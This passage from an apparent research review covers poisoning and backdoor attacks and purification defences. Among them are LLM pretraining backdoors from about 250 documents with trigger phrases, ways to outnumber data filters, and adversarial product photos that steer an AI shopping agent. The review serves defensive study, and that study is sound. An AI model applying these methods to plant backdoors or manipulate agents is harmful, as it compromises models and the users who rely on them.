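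"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, anyone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that people who lack the secret key and can only query the original and altered versions cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. Second, for one particular training algorithm, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. In this second case, the dishonest trainer runs the algorithm correctly on the real data and tampers only with its random numbers, so the training set contains no tampering for purification to remove.

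Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning probably can't achieve this, since it tends to leave statistical traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something close to this for attacks that work only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples produces a network that recognises the trigger, then training is itself a way to learn the trigger from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can do the same. Suppose the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and wrongly fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. The defender's copy, trained on its own examples, then meets the same bound on its overall error:

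$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[\text{trigger}] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[\text{no trigger}].$$

Conversely, an attacker cannot plant a trigger this way if it is too hard for the model to learn. Kaneko tested learnable and hard-to-learn triggers on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

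The defender first needs examples of triggered inputs, and obtaining them may be the hard part. The theorem also excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret trigger, so it gives little assurance about clean-label poisons, which work by changing the images.

A defender might also remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Purifying every training image follows the same principle, but they can prove that their methods work. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To find $x+y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and have the program compute

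$$(x+u) + (y-u).$$

An error planted at the pair $(x,y)$ now rarely affects the answer, because the program works on randomised numbers. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

The method requires a known rule that relates the answer for one input to the answers for other, random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to classification and prediction tasks where the true labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows such a rule for photographs, where the labels of random pictures are little help in deciding whether a given picture shows a dog.

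### A guarantee from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee that does apply to photographs. They divide the training set into $k$ parts, assigning each image by a fixed calculation on its own contents. They then train a separate network on each part and let the networks vote. Adding or removing one training image affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning category has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction cannot change under up to

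$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, leaving out a small correction for ties. With 30 votes for "dog" and 10 for "cat", for example, the answer stays "dog" after any 10 changes. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certain to get the correct label.

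| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The guarantee holds whatever the altered images contain, so it covers cats in hats as well as poisons not yet invented. But on CIFAR-10 it covers only nine changes, which amount to four altered images, whereas the Gradient Matching attacks altered 500. Clean accuracy is also more than 20 points below PureGen's. Splitting the training data into more parts would allow a wider margin of votes, but each network would then learn from fewer images. With 250 parts, a single network learns from about 200 images and has an accuracy of 35.17%.

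If the attacker can change only labels, all the networks can learn their representations from the whole set of unlabelled images. With this approach, Levine and Feizi kept 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while tolerating 392 changed labels. The approach doesn't help against clean-label poisons, but the result suggests that most of the loss in accuracy comes from how many images a network needs.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) supports this view. If its conjecture is true, training networks on separate parts of the data and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the networks need as little data as possible to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues are less hopeful about real datasets, because many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few images, so a method that ignores any small group of images will also ignore them.

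### Poisoned text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training data matters much more than the percentage. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the web text used for training. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

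The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, and Souly and colleagues could not explain why.

Filtering is harder than the tiny percentage of poisoned documents might suggest. If a filter caught 99% of them, an attacker could plant 25,000 instead of 250 and still get 250 through. Those 25,000 would be only 0.016% of the largest training set.

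*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that a more complex backdoor in a leading model might need many more documents than the 250 needed in the pretraining attack. That attack made models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than stealing data, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

Image purifiers have no direct counterpart for text. They depend on small continuous changes, moving pixels slightly towards more natural values. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so replacing one is a visible change. Text also has no equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, such as 8/255, to separate the poison from the content.

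A purifier for text would have to rewrite documents. This might remove an odd string of characters, but Kaneko notes that sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns across many words can also serve as triggers. The harmful part of a poisoned document may also be fluent. Random gibberish should be easy to spot, but a passage that continues in German, or a helpful answer to a dangerous question, looks like ordinary text, so it resembles the cat in a hat more than a faint pattern of pixels.

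### Purifiers that remove protections

Some people poison images for their own protection. Artists use tools such as Glaze and Mist to add faint perturbations that make it harder for image generators to imitate their style. Other methods produce "unlearnable examples", images from which a classifier learns little that is useful. A purifier can't distinguish these perturbations from an attacker's, so it can remove the protection too. Against one method for making unlearnable examples, Bhat's energy version raised a classifier's accuracy from 11.49% to 85.22%.

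*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how weak these protections can be. Its purifier learns from a small number of images, each in protected and unprotected versions, then removes the protection from images it has not seen. Classifiers trained on the cleaned images were almost as accurate as those trained on the originals, and the method also worked against Glaze and Mist. Five of the perturbation methods it removes are also attacks that ECLIPSE defends against, so whether removing them is a defence or a violation depends on who owns the images.

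Purifiers may not need even the few matched pairs. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained two purifiers on public images alone and tested them on 2,100 image-editing tasks with six kinds of protection. The better purifier made edits of protected images much more like edits of the originals, reducing their FID by 50% to 70%. The protections had targeted one model, and rebuilding the image with a different kind of model largely erased them.

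An artist who perturbs an image to protect it is in the same position as a poisoner, since both must choose a perturbation before someone else chooses how to process it. The failure of these protections therefore gives some reason to expect training-data purifiers to work against poisoners who don't know which purifier they face. This evidence is weaker when the defender uses a well-known public purifier, because a poisoner can test each perturbation against that purifier before releasing the data.

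## Does purifying inputs at test time withstand strong attacks?

Input purification gives a classifier some protection, but much less than early tests suggested. The first reported robust accuracy for DiffPure, the best-known method, was about 71% on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks on the same defence have since lowered the best current estimate to about 42%, well below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

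### Long runs of an energy-based model

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) purified test images with Langevin dynamics and passed the results to an ordinary classifier. PureGen later applied the same process to training data. In both methods, the run has to be long enough to remove the perturbation but short enough to leave the picture recognisable.

Purification runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Hill and colleagues used 1,500 steps. Most energy-based models are unsuitable for such long runs because their images look realistic at first but then become oversaturated. Switching to a slower optimiser partway through training solved this.

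The purifier is random, so one image can get different labels on different runs. Hill and colleagues therefore averaged the classifier's scores $f$ over $H$ purified copies $\hat x_h$ of the image:

$$F(x) \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat x_h).$$

They used 150 copies, because with about 10 some images got a wrong label purely by chance.

On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier labelled 84.12% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 78.91% against perturbations made for the classifier alone and 54.90% against an adaptive attack at 8/255. Standard adversarial training scored 45.8% in the same comparison, and earlier purifiers scored between 0.48% and 15%.

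### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie and colleagues replaced the long run with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, adds noise to the attacked image and then removes it.

Their theorem that noise makes clean and attacked images more alike offers limited reassurance, because noise does the same to almost any two sets of images, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the denoised image belongs to the original category.

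A second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat x$ can end up from the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\, C_2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The last two terms represent lost content, so they favour a low noise level. Taken literally, the bound is tightest with no noise at all, when the "purified" image is simply the attacked one. The theorems therefore describe a trade-off without locating the best compromise.

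### Why the gradients mislead

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the purifier and the classifier together. If purification takes $K$ steps, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_K} L ,$$

where $x_K$ is the purified image and $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of step $k$. Standard software stores the internal values of every step until it has worked backwards through all of them. In a test by Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, an energy-based purifier exhausted the processor's memory after 150 steps, a tenth of the length of a full run.

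Researchers therefore used approximations. Hill and colleagues replaced the whole product of matrices with the identity, so they computed the gradient at the purified image and applied it to the original. This is reasonable if purification removes the perturbation and otherwise barely changes the image, but the resulting gradient doesn't show which perturbations survive purification.

In the earlier Langevin purification example, 150 steps kept 86% of a faint outline and 5% of fine speckle. Suppose that each unit of speckle reaching the classifier raises a wrong category's score by 10, and each unit of outline raises it by 2. The approximation makes speckle look five times as effective as outline, but after purification a unit of speckle adds only 0.5 and a unit of outline adds 1.7. The attack therefore concentrates on speckle, which the purifier mostly removes, and the defence looks strong.

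Randomness in the purifier also makes gradients less useful to an attacker, because the purifier will behave differently on the next run than it did when the gradient was computed. Averaging gradients over many random draws helps, but each draw requires another pass through the whole computation, so researchers typically use about 20. Researchers call gradients obfuscated when they fail to guide an attacker for reasons like these.

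### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising equation. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the denoising process with fewer, larger steps and differentiated through those directly. Their gradients were still approximate, but they made the attack much stronger. Under PGD averaged over 20 noise draws, DiffPure had 74.38% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when the attack used the shortened process.

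AutoAttack, the usual standard, was less effective than PGD here and left accuracy at 63.60%. The accuracy of other purifiers fell further. When attacks used more direct gradients instead of the identity approximation, accuracy dropped from 75.59% to 24.06% for one guided diffusion method, and from 47.18% to zero for DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion.

Du and colleagues then computed exact gradients with checkpointing. The attack saves only the random noise and the image passed from each purification step to the next. It recomputes each step's intermediate values as needed during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps graphics memory use constant.

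The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last row is for a closely related diffusion purifier.

| Source | How the attacker gets the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened denoising, PGD | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact, PGD | 41.76% |
| Liu and Wei | Direct, PGD, with the noise known in advance | 23.7% |

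On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 22%, compared with the 40.93% first reported. (Du and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images and 510 from CIFAR-10, since each attack is so slow.)

The energy-based defence did worst, with an accuracy of 49.80% under the identity approximation and 6.08% with exact gradients. The 6.08% is for a retrained copy, because the new attack can't yet handle the sharp corners in the original network's activation functions. The original and the copy held up about equally well under the older attack, so the original would probably do about as badly under the new one. Hill, one of the defence's designers, also worked on the study that broke it.

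Purifiers that clean inputs at test time also seem to depend more on the images they were trained on than purifiers that clean training data do. Bhat cleaned poisoned CIFAR-10 images fairly well with purifiers trained on flowers or faces. When Du and colleagues trained a diffusion purifier on pictures of food and attacked it at test time, only 7.65% of the CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly. With a purifier trained on CINIC-10, which has the same categories as CIFAR-10, 37.89% were.

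Careless measurement can also make a random defence look too weak. Some attacks stop at the first wrong answer, which may come from an unlucky draw of the noise. DiffPure's published accuracy against DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was 46.88%. Du and colleagues got 61.57% when they ran the attack and averaged the scores over 50 purified copies of each image. *DiffBreak*, a 2025 evaluation by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, takes a majority vote over several purified copies, according to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

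### Compression, randomness and geometry

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

To explain the robustness, the researchers separated the effect of the noise from that of the input. They fixed the noise and purified many slightly different versions of one image, which reduced the versions' average distance from their centre from 1.00 to 0.24. When they purified a single image with fresh noise each time, the outputs spread out to a distance of 3.28. The purifier thus compresses the neighbourhood of an image into a small region, and the noise determines where that region lies.

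Compression explains the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and Wei define the compression rate as

$$\frac{\|T(x+\delta) - T(x)\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

where $T$ is the purifier with its random numbers fixed, and they average it over random perturbations $\delta$. With 10 noise steps the rate was 0.55 and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. With 100 steps these were 0.23 and 23.7%, and with 150 steps they were 0.20 and 35.3%. Other ways of running the diffusion model fell on the same curve. This makes sense, because a perturbation that shrinks to a quarter of its length fools the classifier only on images that were already close to a decision boundary. Shrinkage is weaker for changes that lead from one natural-looking image to another, which gives an attacker something to aim for.

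With fresh noise at test time, the same purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD averaged over noise draws. Liu and Wei explain the difference from 23.7% geometrically. Suppose that, for a given draw of the noise, an attack succeeds when it pushes the image further than $\gamma$ in the worst direction. If the perturbation has length $\varepsilon$ and its cosine similarity to that direction is $\rho$, it succeeds when

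$$\rho\,\varepsilon > \gamma .$$

The averaged attack had a $\rho$ of only 0.17, so about a sixth of its length was effective. An attack made for a different draw had a $\rho$ of 0.08. Liu and Wei tested the idea on 1,000 images with an ordinary classifier by gradually rotating a random perturbation towards the adversarial direction. Accuracy usually dropped abruptly at some angle, as the model predicts.

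They conclude that most of DiffPure's reported robustness is an artefact of misleading gradients, and that only the 23.7% is genuine. This seems too harsh if the defender can keep the noise secret. An attacker who must choose one perturbation for all possible draws cannot do better than one who sees the draw first:

$$\max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\mathrm{error}(\delta,\xi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{error}(\delta,\xi)\Big],$$

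where $\xi$ is the noise. Some of the gap between the two sides is real protection, so accuracy against the best possible attacker probably lies between Liu and Wei's figure and the one from exact gradients.

Secret noise gives less protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. A perturbation that works on 30% of draws has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The defender can prevent this by averaging over many purified copies, but each copy requires more computation.

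### More noise and more realistic images

If noise removes perturbations, a purifier could add more of it and find another way to preserve the content. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in January 2026. Their method, NADD, works best with noise many times larger than the full range of pixel values, which leaves almost no trace of the picture. To bring the content back, it mixes the input into each early denoising step:

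$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,D(x) + w\,(x_a + u).$$

Here $D(x)$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, $x_a$ is the possibly attacked input, $u$ is a random offset, and the weight $w$ shrinks as denoising proceeds. Near the end, the method sets $w$ to zero. Without this cut-off, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD scored 59.52% under PGD averaged over noise draws, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times. But the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.01%. NADD needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could attack it with full gradients, which makes the CIFAR-10 result fairly credible. Their ImageNet record of 44.23% is less credible because they measured it only with AutoAttack,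 which had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points. They leave attacks tailored to NADD's correction step to future work.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied purifiers with no randomness. They compressed ImageNet pictures, restored them and passed them to a ResNet-50. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy after JPEG compression was 0.24%. Two learned compressors scored 8.60% and 12.20% in their plain settings, and about 21% when set to produce realistic images. In the realistic setting, a compressor fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, which may cover up the remaining perturbation. Most of the attacks used only ten PGD steps, so longer attacks might lower these figures.

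JPEG compression removed poison from CIFAR-10 almost as well as the learned purifiers did. It fails at test time because a white-box attacker can use a smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding step to find perturbations that survive compression.

### Web pages read by AI agents

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on images given to an AI agent. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, looked at a shop page with five products and had to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker changed the pixel values in a wrong product's photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

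The first attack assumed no knowledge of the defence. The second was adaptive and used exact gradients for the diffusion purifiers. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages and how much each defence lowers its accuracy on clean pages.

| Defence | Cost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
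| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer is a diffusion purifier that adds extra noise where the model's attention is highest. Removing this targeting made little difference, so most of the defence's effect seems to come from the overall noise level.

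The comparison in the third column is somewhat unfair to JPEG, because some of the perturbations were designed to survive ordinary web processing, including JPEG compression at qualities of 60 to 95, noise and blur, but not diffusion. At quality 10, outside that range, JPEG kept accuracy at 68.3% but lowered it by 7.5 points on clean pages. The adaptive column is a better comparison, and diffusion still does much better than JPEG there. An accuracy of 8.3% is worse than choosing among the five products at random, because the attack steers the agent towards one wrong product.

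The 80.8% is the most encouraging result here for input purification, but it is an upper bound. On a subset of 20 pages, using three times as many attack steps and a restart lowered the accuracy of the purifier with a single noise level from 95% to 80%. The same stronger attack barely lowered standard Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy (97.5% to 95.0%), and Lin and colleagues don't report this test for the version with more noise.

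Purifying pages for an agent can also make their text illegible, because diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels, and larger pictures may be shrunk to fit. This problem does not show up with small photographs. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture before purifying it lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution and taking a vote over 20 purified copies lowered it by only 4.0 points.

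### Does it help to make attacks expensive?

Defenders of purification can point out that even an imperfect purifier makes attacks take more computing time. The ImageNet attack by Du and colleagues takes 50 steps with 20 noise draws each, or 1,000 purifications per image. Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure at 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on a single H100 processor, so the purifications alone would take over an hour if run one at a time. Computing the gradients might bring the total to four or five hours, compared with seconds for attacking an undefended classifier.

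But the defender has to purify every image, while the attacker only needs computing time for the images worth attacking. At the same speed, purifying 10,000 images takes more than eleven hours, even without averaging over several copies. If only one of those images is an attack, the defender has used more computing time than the attacker.

Faster purifiers help attackers as well as defenders. The version of Divide-and-Conquer that Lin and colleagues attacked takes about one second per page, and an attack of 60 steps with two noise draws each needs only 120 purifications. Räber and colleagues also object that making gradients hard to compute is not the same as robustness. DiffPure's history supports this objection, because the memory needed for exact gradients protected it only until researchers applied checkpointing, an existing technique.

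An attacker's lack of knowledge may be a more useful obstacle than a lack of computing power. Against attackers who ignored the purifier, Hill and colleagues' defence kept 78.91% accuracy and Divide-and-Conquer kept 87.5%. The adaptive attacker in the web-shop test had to know the agent's model and purifier and the whole page, including the other sellers' products. A seller who uploads one photo may know none of this. But a defender who relies on attackers' ignorance has to keep the purifier secret, and most of the purifiers tested here use diffusion models that anyone can download.

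## What is gained by combining causal structure with purification?

A purifier and a causal prior should in principle address different problems. A purifier removes unnatural-looking noise such as faint speckle, but leaves natural-looking features such as a hat or a pasture. A causal prior should make a classifier ignore the hat and the pasture, but it doesn't remove perturbations, which can still make the classifier misidentify the animal. A system with both defences might therefore resist more attacks than a system with only one.

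Bhat argues only briefly in the thesis for combining causal priors with purification, mostly on the grounds that they share aims. Causal knowledge describes how data are generated, so a model that has it should rely less on the superficial patterns that attackers exploit. A network without causal structure learns too narrow a definition of each category from its training data, and a poisoner can craft images that fit the definition but have unintended effects. Bhat expects causal priors and purification to help networks learn representations that are harder to fool.

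This argument fits backdoors best, because a trigger is a spurious feature by design. It fits Gradient Matching poorly, because that attack plants no shared pattern for a causal prior to exclude. The thesis never tests the two defences together. Its causal experiments use simple drawings, digits and tables of measurements, while its purification experiments use photographs, for which nobody has a detailed causal graph. A direct test would be to train four classifiers on the same poisoned data: one with neither defence, one with only the causal prior, one with only purification, and one with both.

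### CausalDiff's graph and training

CausalDiff (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas, but it defends against evasion attacks, not poisoning. It uses the same graph as CausalAdv, which came from a different team. In this graph, content $C$ causes both the image $X$ and the label $Y$, while style $S$ causes only the image.

In a picture of a horse, content includes the shape of the eyes, ears and nose, while style includes the colour of the coat and the background. An encoder estimates both as lists of numbers, and a diffusion model learns to rebuild the image from them. Inside the diffusion network, style rescales the values in each layer and content shifts them. A classifier receives only the content as input.

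Training maximises what the paper calls the causal information bottleneck:

$$I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(C;S) - \lambda I(X;C,S).$$

The terms, in which $I$ is again mutual information, work as follows:

- $I(X;C,S)$ rewards factors that together describe the image. In practice, training reduces the diffusion model's error in predicting the noise added to the image.
- $I(Y;C)$ rewards content that predicts the label. This becomes the usual classification loss.
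- $-I(C;S)$ penalises overlap between content and style. A helper network tries to predict content from style, and the penalty is large if it does much better when both come from the same image than when they come from different ones.
- $-\lambda I(X;C,S)$ limits how much detail the factors can store. It becomes a penalty for straying from a standard bell curve, as in a variational autoencoder.

The first and last terms contain the same quantity with opposite signs, but they don't cancel because training replaces them with two different losses, one favouring accurate reconstruction and the other favouring simple factors.

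Zhang and colleagues present the overlap penalty as a consequence of the graph, but it is really an addition. They start from $I(X,Y;C,S)$, the information that the factors carry about image and label together. Since the label depends only on content, an exact expansion is

$$I(X,Y;C,S) = I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(X;Y).$$

The training data fix the last term, and no term here penalises overlap between content and style. Content and style are independent in the graph, so $I(C;S)$ is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. But a trained encoder may not keep them independent, which is a good practical reason to add the penalty.

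### Purify, infer, classify

CausalDiff classifies an image in three steps:

1. It purifies the image with five small changes that make it more probable under the diffusion model. For this step the model ignores content and style, which it has learned to do because training hid them 10% of the time.
2. It infers the content and style of the purified image. The encoder makes a first guess, and ten rounds of optimisation then adjust the guess so that the diffusion model can rebuild the image more accurately.
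3. It predicts the label from the content alone.

Any perturbation left after the first step is meant to end up in the style, which the classifier does not receive. The procedure takes about five seconds per image on an A6000 graphics processor, nearly all of it for the second step. An ordinary network takes 0.011 seconds.

### The toy study

Zhang and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data that follow the graph exactly. For each of 2,000 points, they drew eight content numbers and eight style numbers at random and mixed all sixteen with a random matrix to produce the input. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the content numbers was above the median.

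The experiments compared an ordinary classifier, a generative classifier, a causal model with a single set of hidden factors, and a causal model that separates content from style. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to zero when PGD could change each input value by up to 1.2. With a limit of 6.4, the causal model without separation kept 61.4% accuracy and the one with separation kept 71.8%. The average perturbation needed to fool the ordinary classifier had a Euclidean length of 2.14, compared with 9.58 and 10.64 for the two causal models. Most of the improvement was therefore already present without separating content from style.

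The results at 6.4 look too good. If the entries of the random matrix are around 1 in size, changing every input value by 6.4 is enough to move almost any point into the other category. An accurate classifier should then give the other label, which counts as an error. PGD probably failed to find these perturbations. The larger of the two step sizes in the paper is 0.05, so 100 steps can move a value by at most 5 from where the attack starts.

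### Results on photographs and traffic signs

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255, and the StAdv attack slightly warps the image.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean length 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
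| CausalDiff without causal inference | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |

Adversarial training fails against StAdv because it prepares a network only for the kind of perturbation used in training. CausalDiff never trains on attacked images, so its defence isn't specific to one kind of perturbation. Its accuracy under attack, 83.01%, is also well above the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench. But Zhang and colleagues tested 512 images, so the margin of error is about three points.

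On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff had higher robust accuracy than RDC (56.25% versus 53.12%) but much lower clean accuracy (65.62% versus 80.47%). Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of training images per category and their older diffusion model.

The third test used German traffic signs in 43 categories. CausalDiff classified 97.85% of clean images correctly and 80.86% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 92.58% and 74.78% for the best adversarially trained network. The two were almost equal under Euclidean perturbations, at 80.86% and 80.47%. CausalDiff led by eight points in artificial fog. The comparison includes no other purifier, so it can't separate the benefit of causal structure from that of purification.

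### What does each part add?

The last two rows of the CIFAR-10 table come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. Replacing causal inference with an ordinary classifier that labels the purified image lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by 8.4 points, while removing purification lowers it by 13.9 points. Both parts seem to help, and purification helps more.

Purification alone lowers clean accuracy to 83.20%, and adding causal inference brings it back to 90.23%. The attack lowers accuracy by 8.6 points with purification alone and by 7.2 points with the full system. So most of the 8.4-point gain under attack comes from classifying purified images better, whether or not they were attacked. A useful control would be an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on purified images, which might recover much of the same accuracy without a causal graph.

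Limiting the purifier's noise levels made a larger difference than either component. An earlier purifier of the same type, using the same kind of diffusion model, scored 53.32% under AutoAttack. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the rise to 74.61% came from using only the 50 lowest noise levels, because heavier noise also hides the perturbation from the purifier.

The overlap penalty is the part most specific to the causal argument. In the version without purification, robust accuracy was 65.04% with the penalty's weight at zero and 69.14% at the best setting, a difference of 21 images out of 512. Chance could explain some of that difference. Larger weights made the diffusion model collapse.

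### Were the attacks strong enough?

CausalDiff optimises the image and then its factors at test time, which makes it hard to attack for the same reasons as other purifiers. Zhang and colleagues passed gradients through all three steps, as an adaptive attack should, but used the standard AutoAttack. That attack had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points compared with PGD averaged over noise draws.

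They also ran an attack that averages over 20 draws but approximates the gradient. It left CausalDiff with 88.48% accuracy, less than two points below its clean accuracy. The same attack left DiffPure with 81.40%, about twice the 41.76% that Du and colleagues measured with exact gradients, so high accuracy under this attack is weak evidence of robustness. Neither test combined full gradients with averaging. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which proposes another two-part defence, found that averaged PGD lowered the defence's accuracy the most, and reports that result as its robust accuracy.

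Another reason for doubt is that the encoder has no robustness of its own. When Zhang and colleagues classified directly from its first guess, without purification, clean accuracy was 91.99% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. Ten rounds of optimisation raised this to 69.14%. Leaving out momentum, each round changes the content by

$$c_{k+1} = c_k - r\,\nabla_c J(c_k), \qquad r = 0.00001,$$

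where $J$ is the error in rebuilding the image. Unless the gradients are very large, ten such rounds hardly move $c$. The final answer would then nearly always match the encoder's, and a perturbation that fools the encoder should fool the whole system. The 69.14% requires either that the content moves much further than the step size suggests, or that the attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Someone could check by attacking the encoder alone and trying the results on the full system.

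The StAdv result supports the same conclusion. Without purification, CausalDiff scored 91.21% both before and after the attack, so 100 steps of optimisation caused no net drop. This could be real robustness, but when an attack does no damage at all, its gradient is often useless.

The 83.01% is therefore best treated as an upper bound from the designers' own tests. A stronger attack, with 50 steps and 20 noise draws per step, would run the defence 1,000 times. This would take about 80 minutes per image, not counting gradient computation.

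### Treating the poison as a confounder

Causal structure can also defend against poisoned training data, without a purifier. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* groups CausalDiff with a method called CBD as ways to handle triggers that are ordinary objects, but only CBD was designed for backdoors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, describe the attack $B$ as a confounder of the image $X$ and the label $Y$:

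$$X \to Y, \qquad B \to X, \qquad B \to Y.$$

The attacker adds a trigger to the image and also changes the label, which creates a link between the two that has nothing to do with what the picture shows. If the defender knew which images were poisoned, a standard formula would remove the confounding:

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X)) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} P(Y \mid X, B=b)\,P(B=b).$$

The term for this in causal inference is "backdoor adjustment", which is unrelated to backdoor attacks. The defender doesn't know $B$, so CBD uses a network as a proxy for it.

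The first network trains on the poisoned data for only about five passes. Triggers are usually easier to learn than objects, so by then its loss on poisoned images is close to zero while it still makes many mistakes on clean ones. CBD freezes this network and trains a second one, which becomes the classifier. If $R$ is the first network's representation and $Z$ the second's, the second network minimises

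$$\beta I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R).$$

The first two terms are the information bottleneck that Hua and colleagues also used. In practice, the first term becomes a penalty on large values in $Z$. The third term discourages the second network from representing what the first network learned. A third network estimates this term by learning to tell whether a pair $(Z,R)$ comes from one image or two, and the classifier learns to make this difficult.

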